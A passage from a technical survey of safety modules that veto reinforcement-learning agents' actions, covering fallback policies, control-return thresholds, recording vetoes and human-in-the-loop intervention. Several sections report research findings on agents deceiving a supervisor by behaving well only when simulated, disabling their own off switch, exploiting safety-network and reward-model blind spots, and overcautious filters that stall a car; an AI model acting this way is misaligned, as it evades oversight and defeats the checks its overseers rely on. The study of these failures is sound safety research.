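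Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested the fallback policy directly on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They calculated the exact solution and started the car from 250 states in which escape was possible. The image-based fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and one that learned from exact measurements did so in 246. Builders could test an imitation policy the same way, starting from a range of positions and angles near the edge of the road. This would give the fallback policy's own failure rate, which is missing from the original steering experiment.

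The world model's training data have to include the manoeuvres an emergency may require. When the data showed the car only going straight or turning left, the module classified states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to escape. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also notes that most such methods rely on the world model's standard predictions in training and in use, so errors in these predictions affect the fallback policy as well as the alarm.

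A real robot arm had to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills. The module needed no demonstrations of recovery, and it reduced the number of runs in which a weak imitation policy spilled sweets by 63.6%.

### Avoiding spills without stopping the task

Preventing failures doesn't ensure that the robot finishes its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) ran 60 trials per method in which a robot arm had to lift a bag of sweets. Without a filter, the arm succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled sweets in the other 62%. With a filter that switched between the task policy and the fallback policy, it never spilled any, but it still succeeded in only 38% of trials because it failed to lift the bag in the rest.

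Their alternative, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the proposed one that doesn't reduce safety too quickly. Let Q(z, a) be the safety value of action a and let b be the fallback policy's action. The filter accepts a if

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · (Q(z, b) − ε),

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.05, α is 0.85 and the fallback action has a value of 0.45. Any action with a value of at least 0.39 is then acceptable, and the filter picks the one most like the agent's. A higher α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. With this filter, the arm lifted the bag in 80% of trials and never spilled.

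To make this work, they had to change how the values are learned. An ordinary classifier's score barely changes until a state is close to failure, so nearly all actions look equally safe until then. They added a training term that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed examples and needs no extra labels. In a simulated driving task, this reduced the largest jump in the score between successive steps by 86%. The fallback policy also acts cautiously, so its practice data contains few of the actions that a task policy proposes. They therefore drew half the practice data from the task policy. Without that half, the arm spilled sweets in 20% of the trials in a related test.

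LatentCBF assumes that the task policy stays fixed while the safety values are learned. In reinforcement learning the agent keeps changing, so a builder would probably have to update the practice data from time to time. The gain may also be smaller for a car with only three steering commands, because it has few alternatives to the command the agent proposed.

### Recent work on recoverability

Two methods from October 2026 take different approaches to the backup policy. FAITH, by Zhang and colleagues, learns one from the robot's own experience, without a world model. A safety critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards, and the backup policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest predicted harm. A separate filter network then learns to correct dangerous actions proposed by the task policy while changing them as little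 as possible. After training, only the task policy and the filter run, so the backup policy never takes over.

During training, however, the backup policy sometimes controls the robot, which gives the critic examples of recoveries. In a simple simulated braking task, all runs from recoverable starts were safe with these examples, compared with an average of 84% without them. That average came from three training runs with very different results. In a simulated car task, the rate fell from 100% to 97.7% without the examples.

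The filter also has a rule for situations that are already beyond rescue. Its training minimises

(change to the action)² + λ · max(predicted harm + δ, 0),

where δ is a safety margin and λ grows to a large value during training. If some actions are safe, the filter picks one close to the proposal. If none is, the harm term dominates and the filter looks for the action that does the least damage. A module with an ordinary fallback policy has no such rule unless the builder adds one.

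Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep out of protected areas, such as the space around a person. While walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and kept 97% of the reward. A simpler filter based on the robot's overall motion kept 99.71% of runs safe and earned almost the same reward. When something pushed the robot at the start, FAITH kept 85.45% of runs safe, compared with 84.52% for the best simpler filter and 21.53% without one. FAITH did this partly by letting the robot fall away from the person, and it earned less reward than the simpler filters. In these tests, FAITH was therefore only slightly safer than a well-tuned simple filter. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated FAITH on a real humanoid but did not measure how often it failed.

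Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, used a fixed stopping manoeuvre instead of a learned policy. Their four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles to a goal. At each decision, the filter predicts what would happen if the robot slowed to a stop. It checks the predicted position at each of 20 future moments against all 120 distance readings, and requires that the robot can reach a safe final state. If the proposed command would leave too little room to stop, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the combined safety condition. This takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

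SAFTER reached a 90% success rate in training with 30.6% fewer steps than an agent without a filter. It needed 34% to 35% fewer steps than agents whose filters checked only the current clearance, which learned more slowly than the agent with no filter. Another filter that checked the stopping manoeuvre, but calculated the correction differently, learned about as fast as SAFTER. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from looking ahead to check recoverability.

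SAFTER succeeded in 98.8% of runs in a new environment similar to the training maps, 88.6% in one with narrower passages and 61.4% in one with obstacles of different shapes and still tighter gaps. Without a filter, the success rates were 34.2%, 20.8% and 17.4%. The real robot succeeded in 73.3% of 30 trials on one course and 76.7% of 30 on another. Cinun and Hu proved that the filter preserves safety in their simplified continuous model. The proof doesn't cover every feature of the real robot, and the failures on the harder courses show that what it omits can matter a lot.

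Neither method used camera images. FAITH received the robot's joint and motion measurements plus distances to the protected areas, and SAFTER used a laser scanner. A builder with only a camera would have to estimate those distances or learn V from images.

### Returning control

Hilleli and El-Yaniv used the same threshold for taking control from the agent and returning it, so the agent regained control as soon as the score rose above that threshold. The car is then only just out of danger, and the agent may steer straight back into it. Control can switch back and forth several times a second. The steering delay makes this worse, because each command stays active briefly after control switches.

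Using separate thresholds for starting and ending the fallback policy's control, known as hysteresis, reduces switching between policies. Suppose the safety scores are 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a single threshold at 0, control switches four times. If the fallback policy takes over below 0 but gives control back only above 0.5, control switches twice.

*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) changes when control returns to the agent in SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's method for calling in a reference driver. Takeovers still begin when a network predicts a large disagreement between the supervisor and the agent. Once the supervisor is in control, the program can measure the difference between their actions directly, and it returns control only when that difference falls below a second, stricter limit. In three simulated tasks, this reduced the number of switches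 by an average of 60% compared with SafeDAgger. A safety module could also compare the agent's proposals with the fallback policy's actions during a takeover. Agreement alone isn't enough to justify returning control, though, because both policies may be wrong.

Fewer switches matter most when the fallback is a person, who needs time to stop other work and understand the situation. Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden as

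L × (number of switches) + (number of actions by the person),

where L is the time cost of one switch, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because every takeover involves two switches. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20. If L is 30, the burden falls from 620 to 140.

A minimum takeover time is another way to prevent rapid switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a delivery robot with a reinforcement learning controller and a more predictable fallback controller. The learned controller gets control back only if the fallback has driven for a set time and could still handle the state that the learned controller's next action would lead to. The second condition is essential because a car can still be in danger after any fixed time.

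The exit threshold should leave enough room for the agent to make one bad decision. The steering car travels about 2.4 metres before the module can make its next decision and a rescue command can take effect. A module that judges only states should therefore return control with at least that much room beyond the distance the fallback policy needs. A higher exit threshold adds safety but gives the agent less practice near the edge, where it has most to learn about avoiding danger. The builder can record how long each takeover lasts and how soon the next one follows. If a new takeover often begins within a second of the last, the exit threshold is probably too low. If the score doesn't recover within a set time, the fallback policy may be stuck, and the machine should stop and call a person if it can do so safely.

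## Connecting the module to the learning loop

A safety module sits between the agent and the machine. At every decision, the program observes the scene, gets a proposal from the agent, judges it, executes an action, records the result and updates the agent:

```
takeover = no
s = latest images
repeat:
    proposed = agent's action in s, including any random exploration
    score = S(s, proposed)
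    if score < entry threshold: takeover = yes
    if score > exit threshold:  takeover = no
    executed = fallback policy's action if takeover, otherwise proposed
    send executed to the machine
    s_next, r = next images, reward
    store (s, proposed, executed, r, s_next, takeover)
    train the agent on a random sample of stored steps
    s = s_next
```

S is the safety network, and a higher score means safer. A network that scores only states, like the steering car's, does not use the proposed action. If the network scores actions, random exploration has to be applied before the safety check. Otherwise the program would check the agent's preferred command and then send an unchecked random one to the machine.

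After a veto, it makes sense for the program to store both the action the agent proposed and the one the machine executed, a detail many descriptions of such loops omit. A Q-learning update needs just one action and one reward, but storing both actions lets the builder change the update rule later without collecting new data.

### What to record after a veto

Suppose the car is near the left edge of the road. Steering left takes it off the road, and steering right keeps it on and earns a reward of 1. The agent's values for both commands start at 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and we ignore future reward, so each update moves a value halfway towards the recorded reward. The agent proposes left, the module replaces it with right, and the car earns the reward of 1.

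| What the program records | Value of left | Value of right | Choice without the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Left, off the road |
| Right, reward 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| Left, penalty of −1 instead of the reward | −0.5 | 0 | Right |
| Both: left with −1, right with 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Right |

In the first row, the agent learns that steering left works, which is true only while the module corrects it. Further vetoes raise the value of left to 0.75, 0.875 and eventually almost 1. Once the agent has tried steering right, it also learns that right earns 1, so the two commands end up with almost the same value. If the module is then removed, the agent chooses between them more or less arbitrarily.

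Recording the executed action works here only because the rescue earns a positive reward. In the steering car's lane task, a car at the edge of the road is usually outside its target lane and gets −1 even if it steers back correctly. The value of right then falls to −0.5 while left stays at 0, so the agent prefers left. The module vetoes left every time, so the program never records what left would have led to, and its value never changes. (With a neural network, the value of left may drift as training changes the values of other commands, but no evidence about left corrects it.)

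This error can spread to earlier states, because the training target for each step uses the highest Q-value in the next state. In the lane example, that would be the 0 for left, although the module will never let the car steer left there. Krasowski and colleagues describe a remedy called action masking, in which the agent may choose only among the actions the filter accepts. The target becomes

r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) among the accepted actions a′).

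Masking requires a network that judges actions, and the program has to check every action in each state, which means three checks per state for a car with three steering commands. Masking doesn't teach the agent anything about the blocked commands, so it prepares the agent poorly for driving without the module.

The penalty in the table replaces the reward, but in the version Krasowski and colleagues tested, the program adds it to the reward the rescue earned. In the first example this gives 1 − 1 = 0, so left stays at 0 after the first veto, and the agent prefers right only after trying it and earning the reward. But adding the penalty is more robust in the long run. The module steers right in either case, so left and right lead to the same next state, and the value of left settles exactly one point below that of right, whatever the rescue earns. In the lane task, a fixed −1 would leave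 both commands at −1, while an added penalty puts left at −2.

A module that judges only states needs a different rule because it also overrides good proposals, which a penalty on every veto would punish. The builder can instead penalise the last step the agent controlled before the takeover, and Q-learning will pass part of the penalty back to the steps that led there. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that similarly turns the start of an intervention into a negative reward. During the takeover, the program can record the executed actions without a penalty.

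### How learning algorithms respond to vetoes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several algorithms learn when the executed action can differ from the chosen one. They proved that tabular Q-learning, when it records the executed action, learns the values that would be correct if nothing altered the agent's actions, so the agent learns to behave as if the module didn't exist.

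The proof requires the machine to execute every action in every state repeatedly. A module that always blocks left at the edge breaks this condition. Langlois and Everitt note that ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee it either. The result therefore applies to a supervisor who intervenes only sometimes. With a reliable module, the values of blocked actions can stay wrong however long training lasts.

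They also tested Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but uses the Q-value of a particular next action instead of the highest Q-value in the next state. This can be the action the agent's policy chooses ("virtual Sarsa") or the action the machine actually executes ("empirical Sarsa"). A fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and favours those that earn the most reward.

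In one test, the agent first chose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned one point more in each case. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real run, which earned −3. Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs:

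| Algorithm | Learned behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw, gets stopped | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves properly when simulated, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

The evolution strategy received the highest reward because its policy deceived the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable, since their behaviour makes the flaw obvious. In another test, where the agent could disable its own off switch, empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to do so, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did not.

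Taking interventions into account can also be useful. In a third test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink it because they didn't account for the later changes to their actions. The other two algorithms learned to avoid it.

The action that the program records can change the kind of agent Q-learning produces. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the program records the action before the modification, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to account for it. The first and third rows of the left-right table use this kind of record. Penalising vetoes then gives the agent a reason to avoid them, usually by driving more safely. But the agent can also avoid the penalty by finding dangers that the safety network misses, so a falling takeover rate becomes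 weaker evidence of safe driving.

### Comparing the recording schemes

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records from the table on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Their filter replaced an unsafe action with either a random safe action or the closest safe one. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each.

On the drone task, recording the proposed action with an added penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both kinds of correction. On average, agents trained this way outperformed agents trained without a filter. A constant penalty was enough, although Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, or that agents may learn to exploit the penalty.

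Recording the executed action, alone or together with the penalised proposal, improved performance when the filter chose the closest safe action but reduced it when the filter chose a random one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement is often an action the agent's policy would rarely have chosen. This matters most for on-policy algorithms, which assume that their training data comes from the current policy, and the harm was most visible with the on-policy algorithm PPO. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action alone only with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions chosen by another policy.

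Q-learning is off-policy, so the steering car could learn from its fallback policy's actions. A penalty still seems the best starting point, because it also teaches the agent which proposals to avoid. However, Krasowski and colleagues measured the agents' rewards with the filters on, so their reward curves don't directly show how the agents would behave without the filters.

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, tested agents with the module removed. A simulated car has to follow another car at a distance of two seconds. Two fixed rules, the "safety cages", each set a minimum braking force, one based on the time gap to the car in front and the other on the time until a collision at current speeds. If the gap is 1.2 seconds and a collision is 2 seconds away, the minimums are 40% and 25% of full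 braking, respectively. The car applies the highest of these two values and the agent's own, so if the agent outputs 10%, the car brakes at 40%. The agent also loses 0.1 points of reward at each step in which it breaches a cage.

Without the cages, the car had 30 collisions in 5,000 practice runs, and with them it had none. The agent with cages and a penalty also reached the top reward sooner than the one with cages alone or the one without cages. Kuutti and colleagues then removed the cages and tested each agent in 120 runs, about ten hours of driving. Agents with a well-tuned network had no collisions, whether or not they had trained with cages. A deliberately undersized network crashed in all 120 runs if it had trained without cages. If it had trained with them, it never crashed, although it once came within 0.8 seconds of the car in front.

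An agent can therefore learn safe habits from a module and keep them after the module is removed. The result may not carry over fully to a camera-based module, because the cages used exact distances and speeds. Kuutti and colleagues removed the cages only from agents trained with the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the penalty and how much from the braking.

### Why learning can become faster or slower

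A module saves practice time if crashes waste a lot of it. Suppose the car has 60 accidents an hour and loses ten seconds to each, or ten minutes in total. A module that prevents half of them gives the agent five more minutes of driving. If false alarms take up 5% of the resulting 55 minutes, the agent loses just under three minutes and still gains just over two. At 10%, it loses five and a half minutes, which is more than the module saved.

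The module also keeps the agent out of places a good driver would never visit. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, filtered agents earned more reward at the start than unfiltered ones and converged about as fast or faster. One reason they give is that a filtered agent has fewer actions to explore. If the program records the executed actions, an off-policy agent can also learn from the fallback policy's interventions.

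But when the module blocks an action, the agent doesn't see what that action would have done. Krasowski and colleagues note that unfiltered agents may learn more about how the machine moves, because they also experience unsafe actions. The actions the fallback policy chooses most often also become overrepresented in the training data. If the policy nearly always steers right near the edge, the agent sees few examples of any other action there.

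False alarms in places the agent needs to visit do the most lasting harm. The fastest line through a bend often runs along the edge of the road, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv's instructor labelled the edge unsafe. Their module would take control from a racing agent whenever it tried such a line, and more training wouldn't help. Krasowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an overcautious filter leaves a car standing at the side of the road forever.

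### What the optimality theorem requires

To prove that a perfect filter doesn't lower an agent's final performance, Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The commands left and right then do the same thing at the edge of the road, because the filter turns left into right. This corresponds to recording the proposed action with the reward it led to, as in the first row of the left-right table.

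The theorem has three parts. First, the machine stays safe throughout training, whatever the agent proposes. Second, a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one. Third, suppose a policy π earns within δ of the best possible total reward in the filtered environment, from every safe starting state s. If π keeps using the same filter in the original environment, then

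V(s) ≥ V*(s) − δ,

where V is the total discounted reward that π and the filter earn together, and V* is the most that any policy can earn without ever failing.

The third part holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. The agent can therefore still carry out the best safe policy, and nothing it proposes can earn more reward than that policy does. The result only covers behaviour with the filter, so it doesn't contradict the left-right example, in which an agent that has learned to treat left and right as equivalent is optimal with the filter but may leave the road without it.

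A safety network trained on camera images breaks several of the theorem's assumptions:

- A perfect filter stops every unsafe action. If the network misses a danger that happens to earn reward, the agent learns to seek it out.
- A perfect filter never changes a safe action. False alarms do, and a module that judges only states also overrides safe proposals during a takeover.
- The filter must depend only on the current state and the proposed action. A camera doesn't show the full state. With separate entry and exit thresholds, the module's decision also depends on whether a takeover is already under way. The builder can fix this last problem by telling the agent when a takeover is active.
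- The filter must not change during training. Retraining the network or adjusting its threshold changes the environment the agent is learning in.

The steering car does meet some of the theorem's conditions. Its reward network's output always lies between −1 and 1, so the rewards are bounded, and its runs can start in safe positions. But the theorem doesn't supply a learning algorithm that converges, and deep Q-learning in general isn't guaranteed to converge.

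The filter that simulates each proposed action prevented all violations. Oh and colleagues also tested a filter that relied on a learned safety value, much as a camera-based module relies on its network's score, but this filter used more than 40 measurements rather than images.

The learned-value filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either an agent whose run ended at each violation or an algorithm that limits the expected cost of violations. Agents trained with either filter had final performance at least as good as the unfiltered agent's. When the task was to circle inside a walled square, the simulating filter led to clearly better final performance than the learned-value filter. An imperfect filter can therefore be useful, but its errors may reduce performance as well as safety.

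### Taking over when progress stalls

A robot can waste most of its practice time without being in danger, for instance by pushing a plug against the rim of a socket. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person watches and takes the controls when this happens. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes over much of this work. It fits into the learning loop in the same place as a safety module, but reacts to stalled progress instead of danger.

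A value network, trained on successful and failed attempts, estimates from camera images how far the task has progressed, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. If Vₜ is the estimate at step t and ΔVₜ is its change since the previous step, the system calculates

R = (1 − Vₜ) · [(0.005 − ΔVₜ) + 0.9(0.005 − ΔVₜ₋₁) + 0.9²(0.005 − ΔVₜ₋₂) + …]

over the last eight steps. R is positive if progress has averaged less than 0.005 per step, with recent steps counting most. Suppose the estimate has been stuck at 0.4. Each bracket is then 0.005, their weighted sum is about 0.028, and R is about 0.017. If the estimate has instead risen by 0.01 per step to reach 0.4, R is about −0.017. A second network learns to predict R, and the system takes over when the prediction reaches zero. With such small numbers, an error of 0.02 in the prediction could trigger a needless takeover or prevent a useful one.

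After the alarm, the system searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and retrieves a better state that the robot reached later in that attempt. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards this state, eight actions at a time. The program adds these steps to the agent's replay memory, so the agent learns from them. A person can still take over if the robot gets into an unsafe or unfamiliar situation.

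Deng and colleagues tested the system on a real robot arm with two cameras and five tasks: picking up a toy-sized vegetable among other objects, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module into a computer slot, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. They compared it with HIL-SERL, a method in which a person makes all the corrections, and with a version of HIL-SERL that predicts failures and recovers from them.

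| | Average success | Steps controlled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| HIL-SERL with failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human work is convincing because it was large on all five tasks. The higher success rate is less certain. Each method had 20 test attempts per task, and chance alone could produce the difference between 81 and 88 successes out of 100. The failure predictor did poorly where failures were hard to see, such as when the memory module was almost in its slot.

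UniIntervene can't replace a safety network. If a car is making good progress but heading for a barrier, its value estimate keeps rising and R stays negative until it crashes. The two systems could work together, with the safety network taking priority. A builder should record their takeovers separately, since penalising a robot for danger would make little sense if it was only stuck.

### Returning control as the agent improves

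UniIntervene's trigger and recovery policy stay fixed while the agent learns, so they can intervene more than an improving agent needs. In the October 2026 successor by Lin and colleagues, a scheduler learns during training whether to give control to the agent, to a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, or to a program that combines prepared movements for the task, such as opening the gripper and trying the grasp again.

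The scheduler learns a value for each choice by Q-learning. A choice can last many steps, so its training target is

R + γᵏ · (estimated value of the best available choice afterwards),

where k is the number of steps and R is the discounted reward during that time, minus a cost for long turns and for using either form of assistance. This treats a whole takeover as a single long step. The assistance costs encourage the scheduler to let the agent act once it can do the task nearly as well.

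A scheduler that always chose the more reliable helper could not detect that the agent had improved. The system therefore reserves test periods in which only the agent acts. The agent passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The periods get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a large deviation or a safety problem. A person can still step in during these tests, which would be essential on a machine that can do damage.

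Lin and colleagues tested the system on five tasks, three of them from the earlier study. It succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, compared with 83.67% for both UniIntervene and HIL-SERL. A person controlled only 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 18.84% for UniIntervene and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. But the robot still had help in 56.04% of steps, almost all of it automatic.

The assistance declined as the agent improved, at least in a task where the robot had to move a ring. The agent's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, while its success rate without assistance rose from zero to 88.33%.

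All steps go into the agent's main replay memory. Steps controlled by a helper or a person also go into a second memory, which starts with demonstrations. The agent trains on samples from both. A safety module could store its rescues the same way. Rescues soon dropped out of the steering car's short memory, and a second memory would have kept them available. The builder would have to leave out failed rescues, or the agent would learn from those too.

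Much of the result depended on the task-specific program. Without it, success fell to zero in both tasks used for this comparison, because the agent had almost no rewarded attempts to learn from. Without the path controller, success was about 50%. When the system chose among all three controllers at random with fixed probabilities, success was 75% on the ring task and 80% on towel folding, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the learned scheduler. Lin and colleagues didn't test the system without the agent-only periods, so it is unclear how much those contributed.

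## Checking the module while the agent learns

A safety network's score on held-out images measures how well the network handles the situations in the recordings. An agent learning with the module in place soon gets into different situations, so the score can go out of date even if the network hasn't changed.

Suppose a car is learning to race, and the builder tests the network on 1,000 dangerous commands from the first hours of training. Of these, 990 would make the car swerve towards a barrier, and the network catches them all. The other 10 would make it cut a bend across the grass, and the network misses them all, so the miss rate is 1%. The agent receives a penalty for every veto, so it soon proposes fewer swerves, but cutting the bend saves time and never triggers a veto. If the agent later proposes 10 swerves and 40 cut bends over the same distance, the network misses 40 of the 50 dangerous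 commands, or 80%.

### Why the dangers change

Part of the change comes from the agent's growing skill, since an agent that crashes at the first bend never produces pictures of the second. In a short version of their Atari study, Saunders and colleagues note that blocking actions is not a standard classification task, because the agent's situations and actions shift as it learns. The module's interventions add to the shift. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on robots that work behind a safety filter, points out that corrected actions lead to different states from those in the demonstrations. A fallback policy can therefore bring a car into positions that neither the instructor nor the agent would have reached alone.

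Reward is the most troublesome influence, because it draws the agent towards the network's mistakes whenever they increase its reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in networks that supply rewards. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a network scored each attempt from camera images. The network scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of success also raised the success rate, but left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

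Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, so opening the wrong drawer counted as an improvement. By the same reasoning, unsafe behaviour that a safety module fails to veto should become more common if it earns more reward than whatever the agent would otherwise have done. Luo and colleagues didn't test safety networks, but this happened in one of the Atari games.

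### From human blocking to a trained network

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games in three phases. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a new agent play in slow motion and blocked every dangerous action. They then paused the game and trained a safety network on these decisions. Finally, the network took over the blocking while the agent played at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours without human supervision.

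Nothing in an Atari game is dangerous, so the researchers defined a catastrophe for each one: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent could avoid each of these by changing course just beforehand, so the person blocking its actions needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and blocking an action at the last moment can't undo it.

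The network received a colour image of 105 × 80 pixels, which was more detailed than the 42 × 42 greyscale image the agents received in Pong and Road Runner. Convolutional layers processed the image, and two small layers combined the result with the proposed action. The Pong network had only four filters in each of its two convolutional layers. Saunders and colleagues chose a low threshold so that the network would block actions readily.

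The replacement for a blocked action depended on the game:

- In Pong, the program always moved the paddle up.
- In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed the shot.
- In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again. The program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so at least one action was always available.

The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action in place of the reward.

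Blocking affected the data even while the person was still overseeing the agent. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a few vetoes for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that recording enough examples at all three would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

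### Results in the three games

The network prevented every defined catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, where the agent can lose a life in many ways, the network reduced deaths fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. At that rate, an agent would still die about 1,600 times in a run of 16 million frames.

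An earlier version of the Road Runner network failed late in the agent's training. Deaths were rare for most of the run, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. A check after 10 million frames would not have revealed the problem. Losing a life at the right moment can raise the score in this game, and the agent had found a way to do so in situations unlike the network's training examples.

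The earlier spikes had a different cause. Reward fell during them, so the agent was not gaining from the network's mistakes. If accidents and reward rise together, the agent may well have found unsafe behaviour that increases its reward and that the network does not veto.

The 20-minute label correction described earlier, followed by retraining, cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The labeling mistakes had been there from the start, but they mattered much more once the agent could exploit them.

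Saunders and colleagues also tested the Pong network on agents other than the one that had supplied its training data. These were agents with different network designs, one that used another learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The network blocked every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. A safety network can therefore still work with a different agent if the danger is simple enough. In Pong, the network only has to recognise that the paddle is low and about to move down. They report this test only for Pong, so it's unclear whether the Road Runner network would have transferred as well.

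### Agents that forget what is dangerous

Penalties alone didn't make the agent safe. A person blocked its catastrophes at first, and afterwards the agent only received penalties for them. Its catastrophe rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. It also learned more slowly and earned much less reward than the agent with the safety network.

To find out why the problem persisted, the researchers measured how often the Pong agent attempted a catastrophe with learning on and with it off. The safety network blocked these attempts, which would otherwise have been catastrophes. The agent usually picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, and the researchers also compared this with always taking the most probable action.

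| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random exploration while learning stayed on raised the rate, so exploration was probably not the main cause. Turning learning off reduced the rate with or without exploration, which suggests that continued training was erasing what the agent had learned about the danger. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, its new experience contains no examples of it, and updates for other situations can gradually change its behaviour in dangerous ones too. In the trained Pong agent, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The result with learning off therefore depends partly on when the agent was frozen.

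*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already described this pattern in deep Q-networks, which kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they learned. It proposed adding a second network that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps and lowers the agent's training targets accordingly. This second network trains on separate stores of safe and dangerous states, so the dangerous examples never drop out, as they could from the steering car's short replay memory.

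A safety network with fixed weights can't forget in this way, which is a good reason to keep the module on throughout training, even when the agent seems to have learned to avoid unsafe behaviour. The drawback is that the network can't learn about new dangers.

### Using a learned model to save human time

Human supervision is expensive, so later work tried to use it more efficiently. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) added a network that predicts the next state and reward. They trained it on 50 episodes of random behaviour. For the next 150 episodes, a planner used this network to compare random sequences of actions and executed the first action of the best one. The successful episodes gave the reinforcement learning agent a starting policy, which it then trained for another 1,000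 episodes.

Prakash and colleagues had a person block dangerous actions for only the first 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, before a safety network took over. They tested this method in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to avoid a fire and received a simple description of the grid as input. In the other, it had to avoid water around an island and received a 32 × 32 pixel image. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training.

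| | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with safety network | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with safety network | 7 | 22 |

The learned model helped even without a safety network, probably because the agent started with a better policy and made fewer dangerous mistakes. The model also improved the safety network's training data. In the water task, the hybrid's network reached 78% accuracy after 500 steps of human supervision, while a network trained on an ordinary agent's behaviour needed 1,000.

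These results also show that a high score on held-out data doesn't guarantee safety during training. After 1,000 steps of supervision, the hybrid's safety network caught 100% of the unsafe actions in the held-out data for the water task, but the agent still had 22 catastrophes in training, only 78% fewer than without the network. The network trained on an ordinary agent's data caught 96% of the unsafe held-out actions, but the ordinary agent had only 16% fewer catastrophes with a safety network than without one. Prakash and colleagues say it is very hard to train a network to block every unsafe action, especially in states the agent has never met. Both worlds were far simpler than a road seen through a camera, where the gap between held-out scores and safety in training could be wider.

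*Look Before You Leap* (2021) describes another model-based method that saved human time by making dangers more frequent. The researchers hid the penalty for collisions from the agent during the supervised phase, so it didn't quickly learn to avoid obstacles. They also started some runs close to an obstacle. Supervision took about three hours for two simulated tasks and five hours for a third. Each task had only one kind of danger to label.

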